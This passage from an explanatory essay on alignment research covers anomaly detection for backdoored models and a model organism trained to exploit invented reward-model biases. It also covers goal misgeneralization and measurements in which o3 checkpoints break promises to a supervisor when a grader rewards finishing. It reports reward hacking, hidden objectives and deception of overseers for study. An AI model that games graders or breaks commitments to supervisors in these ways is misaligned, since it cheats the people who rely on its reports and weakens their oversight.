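The Alignment Research Center has also turned to estimating how often a model will do something. *Competing with sampling* explains why random trials are a very slow way to measure rare catastrophes. An estimate worked out from the weights might be faster. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple networks with many neurons per layer and random weights. Its method calculates how each layer changes the statistical properties of the input, and it reaches a given accuracy with less computation than random trials need. This is progress on estimation, but random networks have learned nothing, so they contain no concept of safety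 that could be confused with tampering.

Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and use them to predict behaviour. The 20% estimate was for different goals, so the 10% isn't a revision of it. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He still believes explanations will help define goals by the causes of what we observe, although the Center hasn't spent much time on this recently.

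#### Detectors in practice

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many kinds of detector on models deliberately trained to have quirks. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports better results on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model. The method compares the influences behind an output with those behind a trusted set of examples. Across seven attacks on image models and four data sets, it scored 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, while the next best method scored 0.83. It also worked on language models with deliberately disguised backdoors, and could distinguish several abnormal mechanisms within one model.

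These results show that detection by mechanism can work without a general definition. But an attacker adds a backdoor to a network that already does its job, so the two mechanisms may be much easier to separate than two that a network learned together. The Center has suggested harder and more natural tests. In one, a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true, and the detector has to determine which statement the model believed.

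### One concept for the model, two for its owner

Suppose that, in the worst case, no efficient procedure can distinguish predictions of a safe diamond from predictions of successful tampering. The model then has one concept by the consumer criterion. Running the network is efficient, so a later layer that responded differently to the two groups would provide an efficient way to distinguish them. Individual cases could still produce different responses, just as 561 and 563 leave different remainders, but no response could reliably separate the groups.

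Swapping states leads to the same conclusion, with a similar qualification. Copying the state from a tampering case into a safe one might change many details of the predicted footage, but no efficient test of the results could show that the changes were due to tampering.

The training criterion can give a different result. If people label cases by watching the footage, successful tampering gets the same label as safety, so there is one concept by this criterion. If they somehow had perfect labels, the two groups would have different targets and there would be two concepts, even though no amount of training could make the network respond to the difference. The Alignment Research Center concludes that in this situation there would be no knowledge to elicit, since in a deep sense the model wouldn't "know" that it was tampering.

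There are clearly two concepts by the human criterion, because people distinguish a safe diamond from a faked picture of one. The owner also needs two for their purpose. A correct list of the model's concepts would contain only "looks good", and a search targeting that concept could still lose the diamond.

The Fermat test isn't quite an example of this worst case, because the Miller-Rabin test can tell its disjuncts apart. Christiano suspects that tampering may not be one either. Primality has little internal structure, whereas a model that can predict what happens in a room probably represents much about the people and objects in it. If so, the difference between a diamond and a picture of one should affect many of the model's other predictions, and researchers could check how well the model answers questions about them.

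## Whether a model has one goal or many separate habits

Anyone trying to identify a model's goals first has to work out how many it has. A model that puts chocolate in its recipes, adds atomic numbers to its answers and recommends films unprompted may have three separate habits, or one goal that produces all three. Both descriptions fit its past behaviour, but they predict different behaviour in new situations.

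### Fifty-two biases

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model on which they could test the two descriptions (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later translated the same model's activations into text. Reward models learn to score responses from human ratings, and Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that these models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, or preferring Python variables in camelCase to the usual snake_case.

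First, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that discovered these biases. The documents made clear that users do not share the preferences. On multiple-choice questions about this material, the model's average probability for the correct answer rose from 42% to 90%.

Next, Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five. They fine-tuned it on about 74,000 example answers and then used reinforcement learning, rewarding an answer for each of the 47 it exploited. The five held-out biases are that reward models supposedly prefer colour words in Spanish answers, compliments in Chinese answers, an extra rhyme about the task after a poem, and advice to call the emergency services in discussions of law, and penalise any mention of climate change in discussions of the environment. To keep these five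 out of the example answers, the researchers removed every conversation in which one could have applied, including all the Spanish ones.

They then gave the model ordinary chat requests and measured how often it exploited a bias when it had the chance:

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
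| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates aren't zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway.

If the model had learned 47 separate habits, its training would have given it no reason to put colour words in Spanish answers, and the held-out rate should have stayed near 20%. A second model, which had the same later training but never read the documents, ended at 20%. Knowledge of the biases alone also left the rate at 20%, but combining it with the later training raised the rate to 45%. We would expect this if the training taught the model to act on what it knew about reward models.

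Marks and colleagues found that held-out biases had slipped past their filter in a few example answers, which could have affected the result. The model trained on such examples but not on the documents hardly changed, but the documents might have made the examples easier to learn from. The researchers therefore trained another version without any example answers, and it still came to exploit the held-out biases more often. This version was still rewarded for answers that exploited a trained bias and a held-out one together, but that would matter only if it already tended to exploit both together, which would itself suggest that it had linked them.

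The final model still passed up more than half of its chances to do what reward models like, so this can't be its only goal. Marks and colleagues don't suggest that it is.

### Wanting something under a description

One diner orders whatever the chef recommends, and another orders the trout, which the chef happens to recommend tonight. Both get trout, but if the chef recommends duck tomorrow, only the first diner will switch. Philosophers call the first diner's desire *de dicto*, because it is for whatever fits a description, and the second diner's desire *de re*, because it is for a particular thing.

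Marks and colleagues describe their model as having a *de dicto* desire to do what reward models rate highly. A model with only *de re* desires would want chocolate in recipes, camelCase in Python and so on, and it would not matter to it that reward models like these things. ("Want" here is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour.)

There is also a possibility in between. All 52 biases appear in the fictional Oxford study, so the model might have learned to do whatever that study lists. The three candidates make different predictions:

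| Situation | 47 habits | "Do what the Oxford study lists" | "Do what reward models like" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained bias | Exploits it | Exploits it | Exploits it |
| A held-out bias from the documents | Ignores it | Exploits it | Exploits it |
| A new reward-model bias, described in the prompt | Ignores it | Ignores it | Exploits it |
| The same new bias, attributed to mathematicians | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
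| News that reward models now dislike chocolate | Keeps adding chocolate | Keeps adding chocolate | Stops |

The held-out biases are evidence against the 47 separate habits but not against the Oxford list. To distinguish the last two candidates, Marks and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias in reward models, such as a fondness for code blocks or for the word "riveting". They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer exploited the new bias. For comparison, they attributed the same preferences to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. Before the model learned to exploit biases, it followed reward models' preferences about as often as the other groups', but afterwards it followed them more often.

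This supports the last column. But the difference also grew, though less on average, in models that had never read the documents, and Marks and colleagues can't explain why. Some of the effect may therefore be unrelated to the goal they meant to create.

The study did not test the situation in the last row. Both of its tests add biases rather than reverse one that the model had already learned to exploit. A reversal would be the most direct test of whether the model's goal is chocolate itself or whatever reward models favor.

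### The replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with the same documents. They replaced the later training with preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. For each request, they sampled six answers and paired the two that exploited the most biases with the two that exploited the fewest. Exploitation rose for both the trained and the held-out biases.

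They also tried supervised training, in which the model imitates the high-reward answers. This increased exploitation of the trained biases, but their descriptions of the effect on the held-out biases vary slightly. In the main text they say the generalization was worse than with preference training, and in the discussion they say that supervised models did not generalize. In the appendix they report more specifically that exploitation of the held-out biases fell below its level before the supervised training.

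Supervised training on example answers can also produce the broader behaviour. It raised the held-out rate from 20% to 34% in the original study, so we can't conclude that imitation teaches habits and preference training teaches goals. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter may have caused the drop. It was meant to remove every answer that applied a held-out bias or could have applied one, but it may have been worse at recognising the second kind. The remaining data would then include Spanish answers that could have used a colour word and didn't, and a model that imitated them would learn to leave colour words out. Preference training avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between two answers, and usually neither exploits the held-out bias.

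The Llama model did much worse with new biases described in its prompt. It favoured the biases of reward models only slightly over those of other people, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. For Haiku, the same difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. Going by the table above, the Llama model looks more like a model that does what the Oxford study lists. But it may just be worse at applying a fact it read in passing to an unrelated question.

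The count therefore differs between the two models. Haiku seems to have learned something close to the intended goal, while Llama learned something broader than a set of habits and possibly narrower than that goal. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns more generally that results on behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning can vary a lot with training details, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

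#### Feature 30277

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the Llama model, using a sparse autoencoder made for the original Llama. They examined the 20 features most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One of them, feature 30277, fired where the model exploited a bias, including on a country's population in brackets, an unnecessary decimal place, a film recommendation and an appeal to vote. It also fired on passages about the Oxford study in the training documents. The researchers suggest that the model has learned a common mechanism for these behaviours.

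If so, the feature is the most useful kind of disjunctive representation, because a single internal state would stand for the goal behind dozens of behaviours. But in the original model, which had none of these behaviours, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemical terms, and also to text about machine learning. Bracketed numbers and decimal places are common in technical writing, so the old meaning could explain some of the new triggers, though it doesn't easily explain the appeals to vote.

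As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a causal test of feature 30277. The only evidence is when it fires, which isn't enough to determine whether it represents one concept or several. A researcher could subtract the feature from the model's activations and see whether chocolate, film recommendations and Spanish colour words all became rarer in the model's output.

### What each criterion predicts for a new bias

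Suppose the model reads that reward models give higher scores to answers that mention lighthouses. Each of the four criteria gives a different reason to expect, or not to expect, the model to mention them.

Under the consumer criterion, the biases belong to one goal if later parts of the network use the same state to decide whether to exploit any of them. The network must also distinguish the biases, because exploiting one means adding chocolate to a recipe and exploiting another means using camelCase in a Python program. It would therefore at best resemble the partly merged network, with one output that treats the cases alike and another that distinguishes them. Lighthouses should appear in the model's responses if learning about that bias activates the shared state and the network can also retrieve what the bias requires.

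Marks and colleagues have some evidence of such a state in Haiku. They found features for reward-model biases in general, two of which were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn. Steering with features of this kind had large effects on both trained and held-out biases, but often in the wrong direction, so strengthening a feature could make the biased answer less likely. The features therefore affect biased behavior, but we don't yet know whether they work as a common "exploit the bias" signal. The autoencoder in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study had no such general feature, so an analyst who relied on it alone might have counted dozens of goals.

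Under the swap criterion, a researcher would copy the relevant part of the state from a run where the model is about to add chocolate into a run where it is about to name a Python variable. If the model has one goal, it should then write the name in camelCase, just as a state for "book" from a German prompt led to the Chinese word for "book". The swap should change nothing if the model has separate habits, or perhaps produce a variable called chocolate. To test the lighthouse bias, she would copy the same state into an answer about the seaside after the model has read the news. Neither study reports such a swap, and copying only part of a state has all the problems that Sutter and colleagues described.

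The two forms of the training criterion make opposite predictions about lighthouses. The backward-looking form predicts none, because the reinforcement learning rewarded all 47 trained biases by the same rule but did not reward lighthouses. It did not reward the held-out biases either, and for those the same prediction failed. The forward-looking form groups the held-out biases with the trained ones because training on one group changed the response to the other, as in emergent misalignment. It therefore predicts at least some lighthouses. Its predictions depend on the training method, though, because supervised training on Llama moved the two groups in opposite directions.

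"What reward models like" is also a category that people understand, and it covers both lighthouses and chocolate. The human-category criterion therefore predicts that the model will exploit any new bias. But the phrase describes the behaviour of a model with 52 separate habits equally well, so it is evidence of a goal only once that prediction has succeeded.

### One signal, two goals

So far, the danger has been mistaking one goal for many. It is also possible to mistake two goals for one when both fit the same training. The classic example of this problem, called goal misgeneralization, is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs through a level and collects a coin. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in their 2022 experiments, the agent often ran past it to the end of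 the level, because it had learned to go right.

A very simple agent shows how this can happen without any difference in training performance. Let c be 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. A second cue, that the level ends on the right, is always present with strength s. The agent's preference for moving right is

y = w₁c + w₂s.

In training, c is always 1. If both weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent changes w₂ by s times as much as w₁, so the coin and the right-hand end contribute to y in the ratio 1 to s². Suppose training stops when y = 1. If s is 2, the coin contributes 0.2 and the right-hand end 0.8. When the coin moves to the left, y becomes −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, and the agent still runs right. If s is ½, the coin contributes 0.8 and the right-hand end 0.2. Moving the coin to the left then makes y = −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and the agent runs left, towards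 the coin.

Both agents have y = 1 in every training level. The goal depends only on how strongly the network happens to encode each cue, not on the reward. An analyst who looked only at training levels could label the agent's target "the coin" or "the right-hand end" and never find an error.

#### Pleasing the grader or the developer

In language models, the corresponding two goals are doing what the developer wants and doing what the grader (the automatic process that scores answers) rewards. Both goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates them by changing what the model believes.

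They train two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers some feature f and the developer prefers its opposite, and in the other set the preferences are exchanged. They then measure how often each copy produces f:

gap = R(grader prefers f, developer opposes it) − R(grader opposes f, developer prefers it).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. This corresponds to the chef changing the recommendation, and it is the kind of reversal that the study of 52 biases lacked.

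Højmark and colleagues found that they had to set the two parties against each other. In early trials, they changed beliefs about only one party at a time and got about the same results for either party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree with EU law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour depended on the leadership's wishes, but in the test it looked like obedience to the law.

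The most striking results come from two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, taken early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can finish the job only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished |
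|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% break the promise | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. A model trained to cheat on tests, gpt-oss-120b, also became much more responsive to the grader, and its average gap on a coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, the user and the leadership, and checked whether the method identified each model's goal. It did on simple Python tasks, but on the other three tests the model trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the model started out favouring the grader and learned its new goal poorly. That is plausible, but it makes the validation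 less convincing, because these models were meant to have known goals. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pleases graders to protect some other goal.

A deeper limitation comes from ontology identification. The documents describe a "grader" and a "developer" in human terms, and the measurement works only if the model has matching concepts. Højmark and colleagues expect it to, because tracking who sets its tasks and who scores them is useful to any capable model. If the model merged the two into one concept, the documents would be contradictory in terms of that concept, and a small gap wouldn't show that the model was loyal to the developer.

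### Reading the target from inside

Changing a model's beliefs takes a lot of training, so it would be easier to read the target directly from its activations. Højmark and colleagues summarise two attempts by Anthropic to do this. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs that the model was tracking a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, although the prompts did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes detected different internal states for tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model evidently used that representation, though many kinds of interference might also lower the reward.

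Reading a target from activations can also combine two things under one name. In *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B 270 pairs of prompts, with a script supposedly grading the answer in one prompt and a person in the other. They averaged the differences in activations to get a direction for "automated grader". Steering along it made the model more ruthless on several tests, including one in which it can let a person die.

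A commenter pointed out that the prompts differed in two ways. They changed who was grading, and they also changed whether the grade was for correctness or for general quality. He or she separated the two and found that the original direction was a roughly even mixture. The parts behaved differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's answers to personality questions scored 19 for power-seeking without steering. Steering towards a machine grader alone raised the score to 42, whereas steering towards grading for correctness alone lowered it to 13. A random direction of the same size gave 24. Anyone who used the merged direction as a detector for one attitude to grading would be adding together two influences that can pull in opposite directions. (On some of the other tests, the random direction also had large effects, so those comparisons say little.)

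*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning. On the Llama replication, the method easily found words connected with at least a third of the 52 biases. On Spanish text, it found colour words, which belong to a held-out bias. The word "AI" also ranked near the top, and the researchers take this as the biases' common theme. That is a useful clue for an auditor, but the model had read hundreds of thousands of documents about AI, so "AI" could well have become more likely even if the model had learned only separate habits.

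### What each error costs

An analyst who splits one goal into habits will predict too little. For Haiku, a list of 47 habits implies that held-out biases stay at about 20%, but the true figure was 45%. Four teams who didn't know how Marks and colleagues had trained the model also tried to explain its behaviour. Three traced it to reward models and identified more than 90% of the biases. The fourth never found the common cause, identified fewer than 15%, and couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model to do each odd thing separately. The comparison shows how much the right description can help an analyst, but it doesn't fairly measure how much is lost by splitting a goal into habits, because only the first three teams had the training data, which contained the list of biases.

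A developer who thinks the model has 47 separate habits might also choose the wrong fix, training them away one at a time and considering the problem solved. If the model instead has one goal, to do whatever reward models score highly, this training could teach it only that reward models no longer score those 47 behaviors highly.

Merging two goals under one label causes a different kind of damage. Suppose an analyst finds that the late o3 checkpoint usually keeps its promise when it believes that the grader rewards honesty, and labels its goal "being honest". The label fits both a model that values honesty and a model that values the grader's approval. It predicts that the model will break its promise in about 9% of cases, but under the opposite belief the model does so in 87%. As long as honesty and the grader's approval call for the same behavior, every test the model passes seems to confirm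 the label. Searching for plans that satisfy the label would make matters worse if the unwanted goal were easier to satisfy, as with tampering in the vault.

Mistaking two targets for one is therefore usually harder to discover than mistaking one target for several habits. When a model does something that isn't on the list of habits, its analyst has a reason to look for a common cause, as long as the behavior is only mildly surprising, such as putting chocolate in a salad. When one label covers two targets, the analyst sees nothing surprising until the targets call for different behavior, and Højmark and colleagues had to construct situations where they do.

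An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of merging too much, and see a goal where there are only habits or a short list. If the Llama model had the goal of doing what reward models like, it should clearly prefer new biases described in the prompt, but that preference was barely detectable. This mistake mostly leads to false alarms, which waste effort but are easy to correct by testing a few new cases.

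### Goals that are not written down anywhere

A critic could object that a system can have a goal without representing it, so there may be no representation to find. Daniel Dennett's example is a chess program that a rival designer described by saying "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is true and useful to anyone playing against the program, but the program's code contains no such rule. The tendency results from many other rules working together.

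Marks and colleagues' definition allows a model to have an objective without representing it internally. On their account, a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including ones outside its training. By that standard, a complete and correct list of a model's internal concepts could still omit its goal.

The objection is right about wanting, but it is weaker when applied to what the model wants. If a model follows a new preference when an article attributes it to reward models, but not when the article attributes it to mathematicians, some internal state must differ between the two cases. A fixed set of habits could lead a model to include chocolate in its answers without any state for reward models, but it couldn't make the model respond selectively to a preference it had just learned about. A goal defined by a description, such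 as doing what reward models prefer, therefore needs some representation of what fits the description, even if the wanting consists only in how later layers use that representation.

For the same reason, finding the representation doesn't show that the model has the goal. After reading the documents, Haiku could answer questions about the 52 biases with 90% confidence, yet it exploited them hardly more than the original model did. At that stage it presumably had much of the same information about reward models as the final version. The network's use of that information changed afterwards, so a researcher who wants to identify a goal has to examine both whether a concept is there and how the rest of the network uses it.
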